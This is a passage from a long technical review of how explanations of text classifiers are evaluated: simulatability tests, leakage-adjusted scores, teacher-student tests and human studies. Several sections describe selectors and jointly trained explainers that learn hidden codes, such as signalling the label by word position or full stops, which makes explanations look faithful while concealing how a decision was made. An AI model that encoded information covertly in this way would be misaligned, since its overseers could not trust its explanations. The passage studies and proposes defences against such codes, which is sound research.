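|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| BERT, FEVER | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| BART, SNLI | 8.3 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| BART, FEVER | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

SHAP, which tries many combinations of words, beat attention every time but needs far more computation. All three methods helped, but these simulators could also read the text, so the gains can't be compared with Treviso and Martins' scores. Both tasks involve two pieces of text. Marking pairs of related phrases, one from each piece, usually helped more than marking single words, and a shuffled cloud of words can't show these pairs.

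How the explanation was displayed also changed the ranking. When Sun and colleagues listed the important words after the text instead of marking them within it, integrated gradients overtook SHAP for BERT on SNLI. Listing generally worked better for BERT, and marking for BART. In a 2026 thesis that reprints the comparison, Sun concludes that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

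*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* extends this conclusion to large language models. How well a recipient can predict a model's behaviour depends on which evidence the explanation selects and how it presents that evidence. Rankings of this kind now often use a language model as the recipient, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a recipient can predict the model's behaviour without using the explanation.

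## What goes wrong when the explainer is trained to succeed?

When a gradient, erasure or attention explainer sends a poor choice of words, a program in the layperson's role can adapt to it, but the explainer keeps choosing words in the same way. Treviso and Martins also built an explainer that learns, and trained it together with that program to communicate as many of the classifier's decisions as possible. With human readers, it had the best result of any explainer in the study on film reviews and the worst on sentence pairs.

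### Training both sides at once

The classifier stays fixed during training. The explainer is a recurrent network of much the same design, which reads the whole text and picks its words using sparsemax weights. The layperson is the simple program from the other experiments. Training adjusts the explainer and the layperson to reduce the sum of two penalties.

The reconstruction loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the layperson gives to the classifier's label after reading the message. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Because the explainer is also trained to reduce this loss, it learns to send words that this particular layperson finds easy to interpret.

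Treviso and Martins included the faithfulness term to encourage the explainer to take the classifier's decision process into account. The explainer must predict the classifier's internal state, here the average of the numbers the classifier computed for each word, and the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the real average. But the explainer makes this prediction from the whole text, not from the words it sends, so it could predict the internal state perfectly and still send "film" for every positive review.

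Such a code is the main danger, because the reconstruction loss does not favour "superb" over "film" as a sign for "positive". As one of two precautions, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from sending any of 127 stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). This removes some convenient code words but leaves "film" and "movie" available.

They also hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time, because an explainer that always knows the label can pass it on instead of looking for evidence in the text. The probability that the explainer sees the label changes gradually during training and ends at β, which they set to 0.2. A network that can read the whole review can usually work out the label for itself, so hiding the label is only a partial safeguard.

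### Counting the words

To detect a trivial protocol, Treviso and Martins measured how varied the explainer's words were. Their measure was Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is a word's share of all the words sent, and Σ adds up the results for each distinct word. Suppose four explainers each send one word about each of eight reviews.

| Words sent | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Eight different words, once each | 3 bits |
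| "great" four times, "bad" twice, "dull" and "waste" once each | 1.75 bits |
| "film" four times, "movie" four times | 1 bit |
| "great" four times, "bad" four times | 1 bit |

In the third row, each word has a share of one half and contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the total is 1. An entropy of H bits is the same as that of an explainer that uses 2^H words equally often. A low value means that the explainer keeps repeating a few words, as it would with a simple code. But the last two rows have the same entropy, even though anyone could understand "great" and "bad".

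The next table shows what happened on validation texts, which Treviso and Martins had set aside for choosing β.

| β | CSR, film reviews | Entropy, film reviews | CSR, sentence pairs | Entropy, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.04 | 6.16 | 80.74 | 9.81 |
| 0.2 | 98.52 | 6.05 | 93.44 | 9.81 |
| 0.5 | 99.68 | 5.63 | 95.81 | 9.45 |
| 1 | 99.92 | 3.72 | 97.49 | 9.01 |

On film reviews, the other explainers had entropies between 9.13 and 11.38. The ordinary attention explainer's 9.38 is equivalent to about 670 equally common words. The trained explainer's 3.72 is equivalent to 13, yet that explainer communicated almost every decision. Treviso and Martins concluded that CSR doesn't capture the quality of an explanation, and chose 0.2 as a compromise.

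The explainer used little of the vocabulary even at β = 0, when it never saw the label. Its entropy of 6.16 is equivalent to choosing among about 70 equally likely words. Training the two programs together therefore greatly narrowed the choice of words on its own, and access to the label narrowed it further.

### What people made of the messages

The human readers who had judged the other explainers also read the trained explainer's messages. For film reviews, they named the classifier's label in 387 of 400 judgements, compared with 357 for attention. The messages were shorter, averaging 2.7 words instead of five.

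The low entropy on film reviews therefore did not indicate a private code. The explainer sent "great" and "excellent" for the documentary about Mardi Gras beads, and "bland", "badly" and "something" for the bland detective series. Treviso and Martins point out that long reviews contain many common words, such as "good" and "bad", that are strongly linked to the label. An explainer can do well by repeating them.

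On sentence pairs, the same explainer failed with people. The program named the classifier's label for 93.5% of the pairs, but the human readers did so for only 58%, compared with 72% when they were given attention's words. They ticked the "unsure" box for 65% of the messages. Yet the entropy was 9.81, within the other explainers' range of 8.21 to 9.93, so the check gave no reason to suspect these messages, although it had raised suspicion about messages that people could read.

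The design of the layperson program may explain why. A person compares two sentences to decide whether one contradicts the other. The program instead adds numbers representing the message to numbers representing the second sentence, so each word in the message contributes the same amount whatever the second sentence is about. Joint training can make almost any word favour one label, and the explainer can then pick words from the first sentence that favour the intended label. A code that uses thousands of words in this way would have high entropy.

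In one pair from the study, the first sentence describes a woman riding a white horse inside a fence with a horned cow, and the second is "The woman is riding a horse." The explainer sent "cow", "horse", "fence" and "inside", leaving out "woman" and "riding", which a person would have wanted. The program still correctly answered that the first sentence implies the second.

Some of the gap has a more innocent cause, which is that the human readers, who were right 70% of the time, seem to have judged some pairs for themselves. The program matched the classifier on 187 of 200 pairs but gave the true answer on only 157, so it must have repeated at least 30 of the classifier's mistakes. But the readers also judged for themselves with the other explainers' messages, so this can't explain why they did so much worse with these.

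The human test on film reviews shows that the trained explainer's words conveyed the decision very well, but not whether the classifier had relied on them. When a review contains both praise and criticism, the explainer is rewarded most for sending whichever agrees with the label. "Great" for positive is also a code, which every English speaker already knows. On average, the trained explainer's messages overlapped with the attention explainer's by only 20%, partly because they were shorter.

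### Classifiers that choose their own rationale

Rationale models build the same incentive into the classifier. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed the first rationale model for text in 2016, according to Brinner and Zarrieß's *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). Training rewards both parts when the predictor is right and penalizes rationales that are long or whose words are far apart.

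This design is attractive because it offers what *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that words outside the rationale contributed nothing to the prediction. The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which processes every word.

Zheng and colleagues construct an extreme case to show how little the guarantee can mean. They start with an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review. If it predicts "positive", their selector passes on the first word, and if it predicts "negative", the first two words. A predictor trained on these rationales only has to count the words to reproduce the original decision. The finished model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its rationales are worthless as explanations. A neural network could learn to imitate this selector, and there would then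 be no explicit rule to find.

Training may even favour such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features to choose from as labels, and every additional feature carries a penalty, then the best possible selector never picks more than one feature. The selector decides the label itself and signals it by the position it selects, perhaps the first word for "positive" and the second for "negative". The length penalty is meant to make rationales readable, but it penalises this code less than a phrase such as "what a waste of time". *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a real model that selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit and still predicted the digits with optimal accuracy.

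### Do ordinary rationale models use codes?

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation when it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. The selector might encode the label in the positions of the words it selects, or in an arbitrary feature such as the number of commas. It might also signal one label by selecting nothing that suggests any of the others.

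To look for signals of the first kind, they took rationales from trained models and removed the words, leaving only the pattern of selected and unselected positions. They then trained a new classifier to predict the model's decision from this pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Lei's model and for FRESH, a rationale model whose selector and predictor learn separately.

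| Texts | Guessing | Lei's model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.11 | 54.23 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.22 |
| News, four topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.35 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.75 | 58.38 |
| Medical trial reports | 33.33 | 33.45 | 38.88 |

The new classifier received only the positions and matched Lei's model on 69% of film reviews. Another classifier received only counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and total words. It predicted the decision for 57.83% of reviews when the counts came from the rationale and for 51.22% when they came from the whole review, so selecting the rationale had added information about the label.

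These results show that the signal exists, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that they don't prove the predictor uses it. Some of the signal may be harmless. If people tend to put criticism at the end of a review, for example, even a selector that wasn't encoding the label would pick positions that hint at it. 69% is also far below the accuracy of these models, so the positions alone can't account for most of their decisions.

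Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how a code can start by accident. One of their models classified a review as positive about a beer's appearance and gave a single full stop as its rationale. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but an untrained selector happens to send them for 80 of 100 positive reviews and 20 of 100 negative ones. Then 80% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for sending full stops even more consistently for positive reviews.

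Their experiment trained the selector only to pick a random 10% of each review, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. But one trained on whole reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they can't have contained much real opinion. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which means it had mostly memorised accidental patterns. The experiment shows that a predictor readily learns from meaningless fragments, but not that a lasting code always follows.

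Once a bad arrangement exists, neither part can lower its loss by abandoning it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* illustrates this with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The numbers below are losses, so lower is better for both parts.

| | Predictor has learned from the better sentence | Predictor has learned from the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector sends the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
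| Selector sends the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

If the selector and the predictor have both settled on the worse sentence, the loss is 2. It would rise to 10 if only the selector switched, and to 20 if only the predictor did. Switching together would reduce the loss, but training adjusts each model to what the other currently does. The result is a convention in Lewis's sense, though a poor one.

### Keeping the predictor from learning the code

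A code works only if the predictor can decode it, so one defence is to train the predictor separately from the selector, as FRESH does. The positions FRESH selected revealed less than those selected by Lei's model on four of the five sets of texts above, but more on the medical reports. Separate training stops the selector and predictor from adapting to each other, but the predictor still learns from finished rationales and can pick up any regularity in them.

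Another method, REAL-x, trains the predictor on texts with a random half of their features hidden, so that the pattern of gaps carries no information. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), a predictor trained this way does badly when the selector passes it only a few features, probably because such sparse inputs were rare in training. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) fills the gaps with several plausible substitutes before the input reaches the predictor, which makes it harder to read a message from the gaps' positions.

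Brinner and Zarrieß go furthest in this direction. A single network classifies the whole text and marks the words that matter for each label. It learns to choose the marks so that the marked words alone lead it to the right label and the remaining words don't. But it is never trained to classify from marked words, so it has no chance to learn a code. It is also as accurate as an ordinary classifier. However, it can still mark words like "Posting", which mean nothing to a layperson.

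### Adding an opponent

Other researchers keep the selector and predictor together but add an opponent. In a 2019 version by Mo Yu and colleagues, the opponent is trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If the selector sends only a full stop, all the praise and criticism is left over, so the opponent can easily predict the label. Zheng and colleagues found that the selector can get around this by sending every relevant word and also including the first word or two as its signal. The leftover words then don't reveal the label, the predictor uses only the signal, and the longer rationale looks more convincing than before. Treviso and Martins also objected that sending every relevant word makes explanations longer and harder to take in.

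In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train a selector against a rival that imitates it. For the label "positive", the selector picks words from positive reviews, while the rival picks words from negative reviews that will pass as positive. A third program predicts which kind of review the words came from. If the selector picks full stops, the rival can pick just as many. But suppose that "superb" occurs in 12% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The rival can then pick it in at most 2% of its reviews. The selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews.

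Chang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't suffer from codes like the full stop. Their proof treats a text as a bag of words. It assumes that words occur independently once the label is known, and that the selector chooses each word independently. The proof doesn't cover signals that depend on a word's position or on the number of words, although a rival could copy many of those too. Brinner and Zarrieß say the method only partly solves the problem of a selector that makes the decision itself.

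Liu and colleagues use the opponent to attack the predictor. It searches a negative review for a fragment that the predictor will call positive, such as the full stop that the predictor has learned to associate with positive reviews. They then train the predictor to favour neither label for such fragments. The attacker usually succeeded before this training, but afterwards it succeeded around 50% of the time, about as often as if the predictor were guessing.

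The defence also brought rationales closer to the words that people had marked. On three sets of beer reviews, at three lengths of rationale, the match with human marks rose by 0.9 to 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The hotel service results show why accuracy can't reveal the problem. The standard model classified 97.5% of those reviews correctly, but its rationales scored only 33.5 for their match with people's marks. With the defence, its accuracy was 97% and the match rose to 47.1, still less than half of the maximum score.

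More powerful networks haven't removed the difficulty. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) is about the same failures in models built on language models pre-trained on large amounts of text. Liu and colleagues combined their defence with an earlier one, in which the selector and predictor share the part of the network that reads the text. On reviews of how a beer looks, the combination scored 57.7 for matching human marks when built with recurrent networks, but only 33.6 with BERT.

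### Recognising a code

Nobody can list every possible code in advance, so a general test would help. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, observe that some explanations predict the label better than their visible content should allow, and say that these explanations encode the label. An explanation made of selected words does this if the fact that the selector chose a word gives the recipient more information about the label than the word itself does. For example, a full stop contains no information about a beer, so if its selection reveals the label, the explanation encodes the label.

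The definition also covers rationales that look more reasonable, such as the word "disappointed" in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a dominant selector. The selector sends that word only after deciding on "negative", so its choice reveals more than the word itself does. Encoding can also occur when no selector and predictor have learned together. Puli and colleagues found it in explanations generated by a large language model in one of their tests.

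Testing explanations on people is the most direct safeguard against a private code, because people never learned the code. The difference between a program's success rate and a person's is a simple warning sign. For Treviso and Martins' trained explainer, it was 1.75 percentage points on film reviews and 35.5 on sentence pairs. But a test on people costs more than an entropy calculation and has to be repeated whenever the explainer changes. It also wouldn't expose a dominant selector, because that selector's messages make sense to people.

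## Should the recipient still see the explanation when tested?

An explanation can give away the label even without a code. If the explainer in our film example wrote "The review is negative because its author regrets the time spent", anyone could take the label from the word "negative" and ignore the reason. Researchers call this label leakage. It is hard to avoid, because a good reason for a negative label usually sounds negative.

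To deal with leakage, some researchers let the recipient keep the explanation during the test and then estimate how much of the success came from leakage. Others take the explanations away before the test, so the recipient has to predict the classifier's decisions about new texts unaided. This stops the explanation from giving away the answer, but it also requires the recipient to have learned something about the classifier in general, which is more than understanding one decision.

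### Keeping the explanation and correcting for leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the simulator see the explanation during testing. The explanations were written reasons for answers to two tasks, the SNLI sentence pairs and a set of general-knowledge questions with three possible answers each. The simulator was T5, a pre-trained language model that they trained further to predict the answers.

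In their view, a correct prediction says nothing about the explanation if the simulator could have made it from the text alone. They therefore compare the simulator's predictions with and without the explanation. For a text x with explanation e, where S is the simulator and C the model being explained, the gain is:

gain = [S(x, e) = C(x)] − [S(x) = C(x)]

As before, a square bracket equals 1 if the labels inside it match and 0 if they don't. The gain is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

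To detect leakage, they also have the simulator predict the label from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the case counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

LAS = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak.

| Cases | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
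|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 86 | +14 points |

The plain average suggests that the explanations helped a lot. The LAS score is only (20 − 10) / 2 = +5, because the explanations did harm when they didn't reveal the answer. *REV* (2022) describes another measure, rationale quality, which uses the plain average and doesn't adjust for leakage.

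Hase and colleagues don't regard a leaking explanation as bad. In the first sentence of one SNLI pair, a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead. The second sentence says that the men are at church. The correct answer is that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. A person explained this with "You can not infer they are at church", which gives away the answer but is also the reason for it. About 85% of people's explanations leaked on the general-knowledge questions and about 97% on SNLI, as estimated using T5.

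The table below compares people's explanations of their own answers with explanations from three of the four model designs that Hase and colleagues tested. "Right" is the percentage of answers that the simulator predicted correctly from both the text and the explanation.

| Who explains, and when | SNLI: right | SNLI: LAS | Questions: right | Questions: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
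| Model, for every possible answer before choosing one | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
| Model, after choosing an answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Model, without being given its answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |

On the general-knowledge questions, the explanations that produced the most correct predictions had a negative LAS score. The design that generated an argument for every possible answer scored close to people on both tasks, and the differences are within the margin of error.

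The scores are not very stable. When the researchers retrained all the models from other random starting points, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. When they replaced T5 with another language model, the score for people's SNLI explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, so it isn't clear that these explanations helped.

Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator in 600 cases. They agreed fairly well with T5 about which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about which ones helped (0.29). In 159 cases the explanation turned T5's wrong prediction into a right one, but it did the same for the researchers in only 50 of these. They could often predict the answer without it.

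One question was "Where is likely to not just have a kosher restaurant?" The answer was New York City, and the person who chose it explained, "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." Taken literally, this explanation counts against New York City. T5 picked New York City from the explanation alone, but the researcher who saw only the explanation did not.

Crowdworkers also rated the quality of the explanations. Their ratings had little to do with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked. People may like explanations that make the answer obvious, which would make such ratings a poor way to correct for leakage.

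### Does the correction work?

An explanation leaks, by this definition, when the simulator can name the label from the explanation alone. Treviso and Martins count the same outcome as success, so if T5 played their layperson, the CSR would be the share of explanations that leaked. The two measures therefore reflect different views of what an explanation is for. Conveying the label is enough to raise CSR, but it raises LAS only if the simulator predicts better than it could from the text alone.

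With only two labels, a simulator that can't name the right label from the explanation must have named the wrong one. The non-leaking group therefore consists of explanations that suggest the wrong label, such as "hurt" and "horrible" for the favourable review of the Mardi Gras documentary. These make up half the score however rare they are. If 97% of the explanations leak, each non-leaking case counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

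Pruthi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the score can be high even though the explanations are worthless. Suppose that 99 explanations just state the label, which raises the simulator's correct predictions from 66 to 99, and the remaining one changes nothing. The two groups' average gains are 33 points and zero, so the LAS score is about +17, which is higher than the score for people's explanations of the general-knowledge questions.

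This also happens with real data. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculated LAS for several kinds of explanation of general-knowledge questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, careful explanations by people scored 0.365, while sentences that only gave the answer scored 0.506.

Jiang and colleagues propose neutralising words that leak the answer. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and an attribution method finds the words it relies on. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the final simulator trains on all the versions, so it learns not to rely on those words. On this measure, which has a different scale, human-written explanations scored 1.30 and bare answers 0.025. Adding the answer to the human-written explanations barely changed their score (1.33).

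This method works well when an explanation contains both an answer and a separate reason. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. After "The answer is True" is removed, the explanation still includes the useful facts that he is a person and that people can ride horses. But in a film review, the word that gives away the label is often the reason itself. If "waste" made the classifier answer "negative", teaching the simulator to ignore that word removes the explanation as well as the leak. Jiang and colleagues also test whether reasons support the correct answer rather than whether they describe how a classifier reached its own.

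Highlights can leak the label even when the recipient can read the whole text, because the choice of which words to highlight can carry information. For example, if an explainer highlights the start of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one, the position of the highlight reveals the label. Sun describes recent tests that nonetheless keep the highlights in view, on the grounds that they add no information to the text.

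### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi and colleagues use that explainer as a control in their own test, which withholds explanations at the end. They compare the test to university admissions. A student who wants to know how a committee decides can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also explained each past decision, the student should get better at predicting its future ones. A remark such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help, and neither would restating the outcome, which the student already knows.

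Here the classifier is the teacher, and the recipient is the student. One student trains on texts and the classifier's labels. Another trains on the same texts and labels with explanations added. Both then predict the classifier's labels for new texts without any explanations:

value of the explanations = accuracy of the student trained with them − accuracy of the student trained without them

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong. The student could imitate the classifier perfectly if the explanation contained all of its internal settings, so Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words.

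Their control highlighted the first 10% of the words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. This control would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins' game with a trained layperson, but in this test it did not help a student built on the transformer BERT. After 2,000 reviews, that student matched the classifier on 88.3% of new reviews, compared with 92.6% for a student that had seen no highlights.

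The control didn't always fail so clearly. A weaker recurrent student trained on 4,000 reviews scored 71.1% without highlights, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with the control's highlights and 78.1% with highlights chosen by attention. This student learned to predict the highlights as well as the labels, and the extra task may have helped regardless of what was highlighted. With 8,000 reviews, the advantage from the control's highlights almost disappeared, while the advantage from attention's highlights remained.

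When a BERT student learned to imitate people who had labelled 600 film reviews, their highlights raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The student tended to do worse as the researchers removed more of the highlighted words, as one would expect if the test detects good explanations.

### Training an explainer to teach

Fernandes and colleagues turned this test into a training method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). The explainer learns to produce highlights that help the student imitate the classifier better later. Treviso and Martins had already trained an explainer to help a layperson guess the classifier's decision, but their layperson saw the message while guessing. With SMaT, the explainer can't gain anything by signalling the label of the text it is explaining, because the student will be tested without a message.

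The method nests one optimisation inside another. It uses a classifier C, a student S with settings θ, and an explainer E with settings φ.

The inner optimisation trains the student with the explainer held fixed:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises the average of L_sim + β × L_expl

L_sim penalizes the student for failing to predict C(x) and is calculated as −log p, like the reconstruction loss in Treviso and Martins' game. L_expl measures how far the student's own attention weights are from the explainer's highlights, and β sets how much this term counts. The trained student is written θ*(φ) because it depends on the explainer.

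The outer optimisation adjusts the explainer:

φ* = the φ that minimises the average of L_sim on other texts, for the student with settings θ*(φ)

This formula no longer includes L_expl because the student sees no explanations during the test. The explainer can affect the result only through what the student learned earlier. After the test, we can calculate how each small change to the explanations would have changed the result, and use this to revise them.

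Training a new student for every small change to the explainer would take far too long, so Fernandes and colleagues adjust the explainer while training a single student. After each small training step, the program calculates how another step would change the student's predictions on other texts, and how that change depends on φ. It adjusts φ accordingly, discards the trial step and repeats the process.

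The explainer is simple, since φ only determines how much each of the ELECTRA classifier's 48 sets of attention weights contributes to the highlights. Sparsemax reduces many of these contributions to zero. The same mixture applies to every review, which leaves little room for a code that changes between reviews.

Students trained on 500 IMDB reviews without explanations matched the classifier on 81.72% of new reviews. Students taught with SMaT matched it on 91.48%, and those taught with the best untrained explainer, a gradient method, matched it on 84.83%.

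Part of the gap may come from how the researchers converted gradient scores into highlights, which they suggest might explain why the methods they didn't train did so poorly. They used softmax, which gives a word with a strongly negative score almost no weight, and skipped Pruthi and colleagues' step of first selecting the top-scoring words. SMaT's advantage was also smaller on other tasks. For classifying pictures, it raised agreement from 81.16% to 83.09% with the smallest training set. For rating translations, a simple gradient method did slightly better than SMaT with the largest training set.

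SMaT's highlights also resembled people's. The researchers measured the chance that a word people had marked would score higher than a word they hadn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. SMaT reached 0.73, compared with 0.68 for ordinary attention averaged over all layers and 0.53 for integrated gradients. The best single set of attention weights reached 0.75, but finding it required people's highlights, which SMaT didn't use. SMaT's result is encouraging because its training didn't reward highlights for looking sensible. But it shows plausibility, and the researchers advise caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone.

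### What each test measures

The person who wrote our film review wants to understand one decision and can keep the explanation while thinking about it. A test that takes the explanation away could undervalue a good one. Suppose the classifier chose "negative" because of the joke about being five. Hardly any other review contains that joke, so learning this would barely improve a student's accuracy on new reviews, even though it answers the writer's question. The teacher-student test suits someone like the cinema manager with a thousand unread reviews, who needs to know what the classifier generally does.

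A student can also do well in this test without learning much about the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues' classifier was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that became better at judging film reviews would usually agree with it. Highlights on opinion words could teach that skill whether or not the classifier relied on those words. In their test on people, the researchers guarded against this by making sure the classifier was wrong on half of the reviews, but their tests with programs had no such safeguard.

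Counterfactual simulation, in which the recipient predicts the label of an altered review, avoids some of these problems. The recipient already knows the original label, so it does no harm if the explanation reveals it, and they can still consult the explanation while predicting. This test is closer to what our reviewer needs, especially if some of the alterations change the label.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies a similar test to language models that answer questions about short passages. A second language model receives the explanation of one answer and predicts the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the sentences that mattered most raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

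Even in this design, an explanation can improve predictions without revealing much about the model it explains. Reasoning written by one model, Llama, raised the share of exact predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points, but it also raised the share for other models' answers by about 18 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

### Why a trained student is a poor stand-in for a reader

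In SMaT, and in one version of Pruthi and colleagues' test, training changes the student program's settings by tiny amounts until its attention weights resemble the highlights. Nobody can adjust a person's attention this way. A person who sees "Posting" highlighted in a message labelled "atheism" may wonder why, form a guess about the classifier and look for another example. One surprising case can change their mind, whereas SMaT's students had at least 500 reviews to learn from.

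How much an explanation helps such a student may also depend on how easily a neural network can copy it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in translation from German, French and Arabic into English. They scored how much each word of the original mattered for each word of the translation, then fed these scores directly into the attention of a student network and kept them there during the test. Attention-based scores were among the most helpful, while most gradient-based scores helped less.

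Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores. The scores it reproduced more accurately had also helped the student more, and attention's scores were the easiest to reproduce. Attention may therefore have done well in tests with transformer students partly because these students use attention themselves, though it also did well with Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent student, which didn't use attention.

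The results from people give no reason to trust programs as stand-ins for them. Attention explanations did best with Pruthi and colleagues' programs, but that lead disappeared when they tested crowdworkers. Hase and Bansal's earlier test on people also found few clear differences between types of explanation. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test whether SMaT helps people predict a classifier. In their only study with people, they asked three volunteers which explanations of picture labels were closest to their own.

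A language model can at least read an explanation as text. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads explained examples and then predicts the classifier's labels for new ones. But explanations can still leak the label, even to a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that when researchers hid the labels' real names, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every genuine method they tested.

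## Do explanations help people predict or use a text classifier?

A classifier's explanations might help the cinema manager with a thousand unread reviews predict which label the next review will get. They might also help the manager make better decisions, for example by catching reviews that the classifier gets wrong. Or they might just make the manager feel that they understand the classifier. Researchers have tested all three effects, often calling each of them "understanding", but the effects don't always occur together. Someone can feel well informed about a classifier and predict its labels no better than before.

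### Predicting the label

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output, collecting over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates. They used two classifiers, one that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that used a table of facts about a person to decide whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, the closest stored example (a prototype), a series of edits that changes the label, a combination of methods, and Anchor, which looks for a few words whose presence almost guarantees the label.

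In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the new cases again, which had no explanations either time. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the classifier's label for an altered example, first without and then with an explanation of the original example's label.

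The classifier had misclassified half the cases in the forward test, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the true label.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly for film reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added, with both tests combined.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
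| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| Series of edits | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| Combination | +3.80 | +0.33 |

When the researchers grouped the results by type of data, only LIME's gain on income data was statistically significant. For film reviews, no explanation had a clear effect. When they grouped the results by test instead, the only significant gain was 9.53 points, from prototypes in the counterfactual test. Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

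The experiment could also have missed real benefits, because on average only about four people tested each explanation on each type of data. The margins of error on film reviews were 9 to 13 points either way. But participants saw the same material twice, which could have improved their predictions even if the explanations were useless.

In one of the failures, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label, but this doesn't show what happens without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the label would stay the same. After seeing explanations, participants got 7 of 13 answers right. Hase and Bansal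 conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is enough for a label from what the label depends on. They also admit that no real reviewer would write the altered sentence.

Prototypes look promising for questions about altered texts, but they require a classifier built around stored examples. Such a classifier needn't be less accurate. In *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), BERT with prototypes classified 91.5% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 91.3% for ordinary BERT.

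Hase and Bansal required their participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved probabilities and weights. Laypeople would probably have found the task harder.

### Editing a text to change its label

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave 173 crowdworkers a more practical task. Their two classifiers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judge this correctly only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right 88% and 90% of the time. Participants therefore couldn't do well by judging the reviews themselves, and they had few fixed ideas about which words should matter.

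For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident in its label, and they could watch the confidence change as they typed. Their edits had to preserve the reviewer's account of the stay, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. Each person worked on 20 training reviews, where most groups saw explanations, and 10 test reviews, where no one did. A test review followed every two training reviews because Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

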